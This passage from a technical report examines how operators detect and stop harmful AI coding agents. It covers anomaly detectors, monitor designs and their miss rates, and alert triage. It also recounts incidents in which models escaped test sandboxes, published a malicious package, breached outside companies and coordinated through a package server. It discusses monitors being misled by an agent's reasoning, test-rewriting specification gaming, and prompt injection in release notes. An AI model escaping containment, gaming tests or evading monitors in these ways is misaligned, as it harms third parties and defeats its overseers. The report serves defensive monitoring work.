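| Tree ensembles | Content | 0.974 to 0.975 |

Tree ensembles, which combine many simple decision trees, beat the more elaborate neural networks. The best ensemble by AUROC flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of benign ones. Metadata was a poor signal because most attacks in this dataset change a file path or falsify a reply without changing which tools the agent uses. Even when given content, one of the neural networks caught only 36.8% of the 57 test sessions in which the attacker had changed just the inputs. This weakness matters for the dependency agent, because a "read file" call that opens the token file instead of the dependency list differs from a normal call only in its input.

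Zavrak also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors. Researchers often split sessions at random into a training set and a test set, so the same tasks appear in both. A detector can then score well by memorising which tools go with which task. When Zavrak kept each task entirely in one set, the AUROC of the metadata detector fell by almost 26 points, from 0.898 to 0.640, and that of the content detector fell by 10 points. An operator whose agent will face new tasks should therefore discount any result based on a random split.

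The 0.975 may be too high. The benign sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted a single one, so a detector that reads content could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found no such effect in the metadata but could not rule it out for the content. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. These detectors also learned from labelled attacks, so they are closer to classifiers of known attacks than to strict anomaly detectors. Training one variant on benign sessions alone first did not improve its performance once labels were reasonably plentiful.

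Zavrak's detector works only after a session ends. It represents the whole session as a graph of tool calls and the links between them, and combines information from all the calls into one verdict. Zavrak therefore recommends it for audits and investigations, and mentions live detection on partial sessions as possible future work.

Other detectors work during the session. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 with a delay of 32 milliseconds. Language models used as judges reach an F1 of up to 0.95, but the paper rules them out because they take 556 to 734 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a coding agent. Installing packages took the dependency agent 42 seconds in the earlier log, and an operator would accept another second's wait before a release. A bigger concern is that Trajectory Guard's scores come from synthetic benchmarks. Zavrak cites another detector,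 trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of benign cases.

*TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that periodically checks an agent's trace and halts the agent before its next step if something looks wrong. The detector mainly targets malfunctions, such as made-up tool inputs, endless loops and redundant actions. General-purpose language models struggled to recognise these anomalies, and a specially trained model did better.

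### Baselines per agent, per task and per peer group

A baseline for a single agent is useful only if the agent has stable habits. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, provide the best evidence that coding agents do. They analysed 143,209 traces of agents fixing bugs and summarised each agent's style in eight measures, such as how much it explores, how often it runs tests and whether it reviews its changes before finishing. They then tried to recognise 111 agents in one set of repositories from their profiles in another, and succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Some agents may have been easier to recognise because they had worked on different mixes of tasks, but the success rate was 90.3% in a smaller test in which 16 agents all did the same tasks in five programming languages.

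This is consistent with the argument in *AI Identity* that nobody can reliably recognise an agent by its habits. Each profile in the larger test averages roughly 600 runs, and a single run can look quite different. The profiles also identify a type of agent, a particular model with particular software and settings around it. Two dependency agents of the same type would have much the same profile, even if one belonged to an attacker.

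Changing any part of that combination can change the habits. Badertdinov and Golubev found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to "xHigh" increased its average number of actions per task from 24.2 to 43.4. When they moved Claude Opus 4.7 from a generic set of tools to Anthropic's Claude Code, the share of edits it made with a built-in editing tool rose from 37.0% to 92.4%. Habits also differ between models. In *AutoSpec* (2026), a study of agents that write machine-checked proofs about software, reading made up 16% of tool calls for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53% for GLM 5.3. An operator therefore cannot use a baseline from a different model, and needs a new one after changing a setting or after a model update, which a later section discusses.

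A per-task baseline compares an update only with other updates, which matters when one agent does several jobs. If the dependency agent also wrote the library's documentation, long sessions of web browsing would count as normal in a baseline that mixed both jobs, and they wouldn't be flagged during an update. Badertdinov and Golubev handled this in their smaller test by subtracting the average behaviour of all agents on a task from each agent's behaviour, which leaves what is particular to that agent. But dividing the history by task leaves less data for each baseline, and someone has to label the tasks correctly. The code host and the registry usually don't know what task an agent has, and a hostile operator could lie about it.

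Peer-group baselines compare an agent with others that do similar work, as security teams already do with people. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a system that records how many applications, addresses and devices a user has used in the past 14 days, how many kinds of request appeared and what share of logins succeeded. It builds the same baselines for categories of staff, such as marketing and finance. A code host could build peer-group baselines for dependency agents because it sees thousands of them. Comparing an agent with its peers can expose bad behaviour that began on its first day and so became part of its own baseline.

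However, comparing an agent with its peers is little help when they all go wrong together. Many dependency agents read the same release notes, so an instruction injected into those notes could lead hundreds of agents to add the same malicious package within an hour. None would stand out from the group, although each would depart from its own past behaviour. Operators and platforms therefore have reason to keep baselines for both individual agents and peer groups.

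Commercial products have begun to offer baselines for agents. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns the normal activity of each agent that has an identity in Microsoft's login system. It flags access to unfamiliar resources, sudden increases in sign-ins and failed access attempts. It also assigns each agent a low, medium or high risk level, which can lead to an automatic block. All of its detections for agents run offline. Because it relies on sign-ins and access to resources, it would probably miss an agent that misused a resource it opened every day.

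Research on detecting harm by coding agents is scarce. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security, of which about three (3.5%) dealt with agents that execute code. Badertdinov and Golubev showed in a large study that such agents have recognisable habits, but they did not test whether a detector could find an attack among the agents' traces. Deng leaves anomaly detection to future work.

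### New agents with no history

The anomaly score is unreliable when it is based on little history. A step that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, so detectors usually add a small allowance to the counts, such as one extra for every possible step. Suppose the dependency agent can make ten kinds of call, has edited files 990 times and has never opened the token file immediately afterwards. The estimated probability of that step is 1/(990 + 10), or 0.001, as in the earlier example. After only ten edits, the estimate is 1/(10 + 10), or 0.05, and the surprise falls from 6.9 to 3.0. A routine call that had followed one of those ten edits would have a surprise of 2.3, so the detector could barely distinguish the two.

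A waiting period is the simplest remedy. Microsoft allows one of its checks on human users 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, to learn a new person's behaviour. Neither limit suits agents well. A busy agent could log in ten times in an hour, doing the same task each time, and an agent that runs every Monday would complete only two sessions in 14 days.

The operator can also create a history in advance, much as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages. The maintainers could have the dependency agent repeat a few hundred past updates on an isolated machine, without real credentials, and build the first baseline from those traces. That baseline would cover only the situations they thought to include. Results from public benchmarks are a weaker substitute, since Badertdinov and Golubev warn that the profiles may not carry over to real work and that models may recognise when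 they are being tested. If the agent has worked elsewhere, its previous host could send a signed baseline, as Sharif's draft format allows.

In an open ecosystem, new agents join the code host all the time, and a hostile operator can abandon an agent with a bad record and register another. If the host treated every agent without a history as suspicious, it would flag every honest newcomer, but if it treated them all as normal, an attacker could always start over. In an agent's first days, a peer-group baseline is often the only one available. The host and the maintainers can also let a new agent open pull requests from a fork immediately, but withhold the publishing token until the agent has a record that a detector can use.

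## Checking actions against rules or with a second model

An operator can check an agent's actions from its first day, before there is a baseline of normal behavior. A rule checker compares each tool call with a written policy. A model-based monitor is a second language model that reads the task, the proposed action and sometimes the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the action is in scope. Both can give a specific reason for an alert, whereas an anomaly score only indicates that something was unusual.

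### One rule and one judgement

Suppose the maintainers give the dependency agent a rule that blocks any tool call whose inputs contain the path of the file that holds the publishing token. The checker searches each call's inputs for that path, so it allows the agent to read the dependency list but not the token file. This check takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. But it would also allow the install script in the parser example, because the inputs at event 4 contained only "install packages".

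Zhang and colleagues call this a single-event rule. They also use sequence rules, which depend on what happened earlier in the trace. A sequence rule could address an agent that deletes a test it cannot pass by holding the pull request if the agent edits or deletes a test file after a test has failed in the same session. The rule would also hold a legitimate update in which the new parser's developers had changed its output on purpose and the old test was out of date. Someone has to read the test and the release notes to tell the two cases apart.

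Rules also tend to get looser as people use them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write allow rules for commands they no longer want to approve by hand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect.

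Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most approval prompts with a model-based monitor. Ordinary code first allows edits to files inside the project and tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model with a fixed set of instructions. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The classifier treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

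Suppose the dependency agent, told to "update outdated dependencies", finds a publishing token and proposes to release a new version of the library so that a fix takes effect. The default block list includes searching for usable credentials, and its exceptions cover standard ways of logging in but not a token that the agent came across. The user's request does not mention a release either. The classifier should therefore deny the call and return the reason to the agent, which can carry on with the update or ask the user. Installing packages that the project already declares is an exception, so event 4 would pass this check too.

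If the agent instead rewrote the failing test so that it always passed, the classifier would never receive the action, because auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control. In an open-source library, whoever reviews the pull request would have to catch the rewritten test.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite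 the branch's history.

For most users, the alternative to auto mode is to review commands themselves, which catches far fewer dangerous ones by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected only about 5%. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so maintainers might be more careful with their own library. Still, users approve 97% of Claude Code's real prompts, which suggests that they don't read them closely.

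### Before the action or afterwards

Either kind of check can run as a blocking monitor or an offline monitor.

| | Blocking monitor | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for each verdict | None |
| Cost | Every checked call needs an immediate verdict | The operator can review a sample, or wait for cheap computing time |
| Evidence | The trace up to the proposed action | The whole trace, including what the action did |
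| What it can prevent | The action itself | Repetition and further damage |
| Effect of a false alarm | Interrupts honest work | Takes up a reviewer's time |

For the dependency agent, an offline monitor is adequate for pull requests, since a maintainer can close a bad one. Publishing a release needs a blocking monitor, because users can install the release before any review begins. The delay matters little here, because the agent publishes rarely and can wait for the monitor's decision.

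False alarms are a stronger objection to blocking, but auto mode makes them less disruptive by letting the agent continue after a denial. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. This suits an agent that has overreached by accident, but it is riskier with one that keeps trying to get around the checks, because that agent gets several attempts and an explanation after each denial.

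Anthropic chose a stricter response for its own safety tests in the summer of 2026, after the incidents described below. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

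### A cheap gate in front of the auditor

Having a capable model judge every action takes a lot of compute, so designers often run a lighter check first. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flags. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear false alarms but can't catch harmful actions that the first let through.

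Anthropic reports that the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions it had flagged.

The first stage of Zhang and colleagues' system is a deterministic gate, a set of rules that ordinary code applies. The gate selects actions for a language model to audit before they run. The auditor receives the task, the agent's recent records (including its reasoning) and a description of the rules that fired. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and terminates the agent.

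The researchers did not write the gate's rules by hand. They began with a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Another language model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions together over five rounds, working from examples of missed harm and false alarms. They kept a revision only if it raised this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ × C/C₀

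TPR is the share of harmful runs that the system flags, and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it flags. C is the average number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) used to audit a run, and C₀ is the same figure for the starting version. Zhang and colleagues set λ, the weight on token use, to 0.1, so cutting token use from its starting level to zero would raise J only as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in TPR. After the fifth round, J on the tuning data was 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7/34.3), or 0.829, compared with 0.325 at the start.

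They then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of office agents doing tasks not used for tuning. Of these runs, 81 were harmful.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

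The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens but caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. False alarms fell from eight of the 68 harmless runs to four. The untuned gate called the auditor almost three times as often as the tuned gate but caught half as many harmful runs, so the choice of actions to audit and the auditor's instructions matter more than the number of audits.

Ten harmful runs were caught only by auditing every action. In five of them, the gate had skipped the crucial action, and one of these was a dependency upgrade that the gate's keywords did not cover. This is a problem for the running example, where the agent only upgrades dependencies. The maintainers would have to add a rule for upgrades, and the gate would then save much less auditing.

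Two other results make the headline figures less certain. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged eight of 33 harmless runs (24.2%). In addition, 14 of the 59 detections occurred only because the auditing model's provider refused to process the request. Its safety filter had reacted to harmful content in the trace, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alert. Without those refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The filter blocked one request because the agent's task involved taking screenshots "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible, but an operator can't rely on a filter it doesn't control to keep behaving the same way.

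In two simulations with several cooperating agents, the gated system caught all 20 attacks without a false alarm and used more than 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. However, the harmless runs were easy to clear because they contained no legitimate sensitive operations. A useful monitor must allow such operations, for example when a maintainer's release job uses a publishing token.

### Trading misses against false alarms

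In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models work as monitors in general. They paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task, then asked 22 models to classify the 3,010 samples. The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is what this report calls the false positive rate.

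Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. A stricter threshold on a single monitor always produces more correct alerts and more false alarms, but a better model can lower both error rates. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best balances, while many of the others were worse than at least one other model on both rates. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but Anthropic's newer figures show the same trade-off.

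Detection varied a lot with the kind of misbehaviour, and monitors were best at detecting open violations of safety rules or permissions, such as changing a file's permissions without authority. When Yang and colleagues asked them to quote evidence for an accusation, the monitors missed fewer of these violations but raised many more false alarms. Apparently a monitor that has to quote a suspicious passage will often find one in harmless text.

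Specification gaming is closer to what a coding agent does when it overreaches. The agent meets the literal requirements of the task but not its purpose, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the code. Monitors varied widely in how well they detected this, and training did not help. When Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate for such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%. After training on all their data, it missed 70% of one kind of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Training a monitor on past incidents may therefore make it worse at detecting new ones.

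The benchmark consists mostly of answers to questions, solutions to problems and pieces of code. Hours of an agent's work are harder to judge, because individually harmless steps can add up to harm and the agent's own account of its work builds up in the trace.

### Tests on real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides rare evidence of how monitors perform on long traces of real harm. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same external partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody stopped the models at the time. Anthropic found the incidents later by scanning its transcripts. It disclosed three on 30 July 2026 and added the fourth in September.

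The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. An internal research model got into an outside system but stopped when it identified its target as real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying to abort a task it could not complete.

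Anthropic then ran its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (blocking) | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor, given the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
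| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Would probably have missed it |

Auto mode would have stopped or redirected two of the three models. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was denied again, and three denials in a row would have brought in a human. The internal research model's work looked much like an ordinary security exercise, and under auto mode's instructions the classifier should not block an exercise that the user intended. This policy is reasonable, but it relies on somebody having set up the exercise correctly.

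The offline monitor failed on the worst incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and the monitor accepted this as a reason to permit the attack. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Anthropic doesn't think the model was trying to evade oversight. The company's evidence suggests that the model's reasoning was biased toward interpretations that let it continue, which means an agent can mislead a monitor without intending to.

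Anthropic also reports that its newest blocking monitors, built after the incidents to detect escapes from test environments, catch this behaviour reliably, but it gives no figures. A third set of classifiers, which prevent customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three models as soon as they received the instructions for the exercise. Anthropic therefore scored the models' actions separately, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in legitimate security tests because they would stop those tests too.

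OpenAI ran a similar check after its own models compromised Hugging Face in July. Its coding product, Codex, has an auto-review mode in which another model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions and can block it or ask the user to confirm it before it runs. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also states that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for these tests.

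In both cases, a developer tested its own tools afterwards on incidents it already knew about. Such a test can show that a monitor fails, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a failure. Success is weaker evidence, because a monitor can easily flag a known attack if it also flags a lot of honest work. Neither company reports how its monitor performed on harmless runs of the same kind of exercise. Replaying old transcripts also cannot test whether an alert reaches somebody who acts on it.

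Most outside tests use synthetic attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted attacks into recorded coding sessions and reported the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the full set of attacks, including some Anthropic had never had access to.

Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. With the monitors switched off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so the models themselves resisted almost all attacks and left auto mode little to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without auto-review was 19.03%, which suggests that OpenAI's monitor stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise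 have worked. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

### METR's assessment

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has assessed Anthropic's monitoring as part of a wider assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The argument relies partly on two layers of protection: monitoring after the event, and blocking measures such as classifiers, isolated environments and reviews of code changes.

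In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

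This review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. It is therefore better evidence about how strong Anthropic's case was than about how many incidents its monitors miss. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In September, METR agreed to investigate the four incidents with much wider access to transcripts and staff.

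### Whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning

The Mythos 5 result is a strong argument for withholding an agent's reasoning from the monitor. Anthropic had already done so in auto mode, whose classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results of tool calls because they may contain injected instructions. If the release notes for a new parser contained an instruction for every AI reader to approve the next upload, a monitor that read them could be misled in the same way as the agent.

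This was also the most accurate arrangement Anthropic tried. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A monitor needs to know what the operator wanted, and the agent's interpretation is a poor substitute for that information.

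Withholding this much can hide evidence the monitor needs. If the dependency agent adds an unfamiliar package, a monitor without tool results cannot tell whether the name came from the migration guide or the agent made it up. The incident with the internal research model is a better argument for including the reasoning. The model's actions looked like a normal exercise, and Anthropic's offline monitor flagged the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. OpenAI's claim that it would have had more than a day's warning also depends on a monitor that reads reasoning.

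An agent's reasoning is thus most useful to a monitor when the actions look innocent, and most dangerous when it gives a good excuse for actions that look bad. This suggests using two monitors. Before an irreversible action such as a release, a blocking monitor should judge only the operator's request and the action. An offline monitor can read everything, including the reasoning, and look for intentions that the actions don't reveal. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary for the same reason. An operator could also run the offline monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person examine any trace where the verdicts differ, as they would have for Mythos 5's trace. The second pass would roughly double the cost, and alerts from either pass would add to the false alarms.

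The reasoning also has to remain fairly candid. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic tries not to do this, but found in spring 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the reasoning when rewarding the model.

Only operators have this choice to make, since code hosts and maintainers normally don't receive the reasoning.

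## False alarms, triage and the time it takes to stop an agent

An alert is only useful if someone takes it seriously and stops the agent before it does much more damage. This is difficult because harmful sessions are so rare that most alerts are false, and because an agent can do a lot while people are working out what an alert means.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a code host monitors 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1% of the 99,990 harmless sessions). Its precision is 9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9), or 0.94%, so a reviewer has to open more than 100 alerts, on average, to find one harmful session. At five minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take about ten people working full time.

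Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(harmful | alert) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful (0.0001), d is the detection rate (0.95) and f is the false positive rate (0.01). Because b is tiny, better detection barely helps. A monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would still have a precision of only 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more:

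| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,500 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, ignoring how common it is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to falsely flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch half of the intrusions.

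Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for break-ins were guesses, and the ten harmful sessions in the example above are also a guess. If 100 of the 100,000 sessions were harmful, the same monitor's precision would rise to 8.7%, but more than nine in ten alerts would still be false.

Nearly all the alerts from the detectors described earlier would be false at the code host. TraceAegis, which learns an agent's workflow, had an F1 score of 0.965 in its test, where it flagged about 10 of 300 benign traces from the clinic agent. At that rate, the code host would get 3,300 false alerts a day, and at most 0.3% of its alerts would be real. Zavrak's best detector flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of benign ones, so about 0.13% of its alerts at the code host would be real.

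False-alarm rates per tool call can't be compared directly with rates per session, because a session can contain many calls. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, which could affect more sessions than a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of sessions. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Real errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true figure should be lower.

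Axelsson believed that security staff would quickly learn to ignore alarms if a large share of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers who had already answered many prompts rejected fewer of the dangerous commands, which is consistent with Axelsson's view.

### Getting from a thousand alerts to a few

Triage means sorting alerts into those that need a response and those that don't. It usually starts with a second, more careful monitor checking whatever the first one flags. Auto mode's second stage dismissed about 95% of false alarms and 11% of real ones. If a second stage at the code host did as well, it would leave 50 false alerts and 8.5 true ones a day, for a precision of about 14%. Two people could comfortably review those, but nobody would look at the one additional harmful session a day that the second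 stage dismissed.

Another approach is to combine several weak signals. Bayes' rule is simpler here if written in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × d / f

An alert from the code host's monitor multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 95, from about 1:10,000 to about 1:105. If a second signal were just as strong and independent of the first, the odds would rise to about 0.9:1, and nearly half of the sessions that set off both would be harmful. For the dependency agent, the two signals might be an install script that opens the token file and a connection to a server the agent has never contacted. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a legitimate release job opens the token file and then connects to npm, so those two events often occur together in harmless sessions.

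Triage can involve searching a large number of records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests and found three of the four incidents described in the previous section. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing files for METR, and found in it the fourth incident, which dated from January.

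Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from model training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found one incident per 120 million transcripts. A person reading the 9.2 million at five minutes each would need almost 400 years of full-time work, so a model had to read them. If the model had wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, people would still have had about 920 false alarms to check. The scan found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but the test was easy because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A first stage that looks for internet access will also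 miss an agent that does harm without it.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

The alerts about agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were real, and staff investigated them, but the agents carried on for weeks. False alarms therefore can't explain what went wrong.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, an internal server that supplied copies of public packages. In May, during training, agents that were stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving notes for one another on this server. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through it. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and gives times in UTC.

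| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning did not lead to a shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see what answers | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
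| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server's accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two linked their investigations |

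The team that saw the first signs in May had good evidence, but it doesn't seem to have reached many people outside the team. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI is now drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

The port-sweep alert is the most instructive one. Detection and much of the triage worked. Responders correctly recognised that agents in a test were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, and the problem was their decision. OpenAI doesn't explain that decision, but scanning a network is ordinary in a hacking test, which was probably a factor. Responders who expect agents to attack things need a way to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The agents had also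 gained administrator access to the server the evening before, which responders only discovered on 5 July.

The response on 5 July was much more thorough, but it dealt with the server rather than the agents. OpenAI closed the hole they had used, removed the password they shared, and reported the flaw to the server's developer. The same kind of agent then went back to the same test. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so the agents still had reason to look for another way out. They reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming.

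*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned collaboration between 7 and 13 July. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI.

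OpenAI's link to the Hugging Face breach was discovered partly by luck. OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible through this request for help.

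### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts through the company's security telemetry (the records its systems send to the security team) and separates real signals from daily noise. The system flagged the attack by correlating several signals rather than from any single alert, which is the second approach to triage described above.

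Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after the compromise ended and three days before OpenAI's alert. It may have noticed first partly because suspicious activity was easier for it to interpret. Nobody at Hugging Face had authorised an agent to collect passwords from its servers, so any sign of this was cause for alarm. OpenAI was deliberately running hacking tests, and its staff routinely saw suspicious activity from them.

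Hugging Face next had to work out what had happened from an attack log of more than 17,000 events. It had AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. An open-source project can realistically follow this advice only if somebody lends it the hardware.

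The attack took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that paging used to be slower.

### Where the time goes

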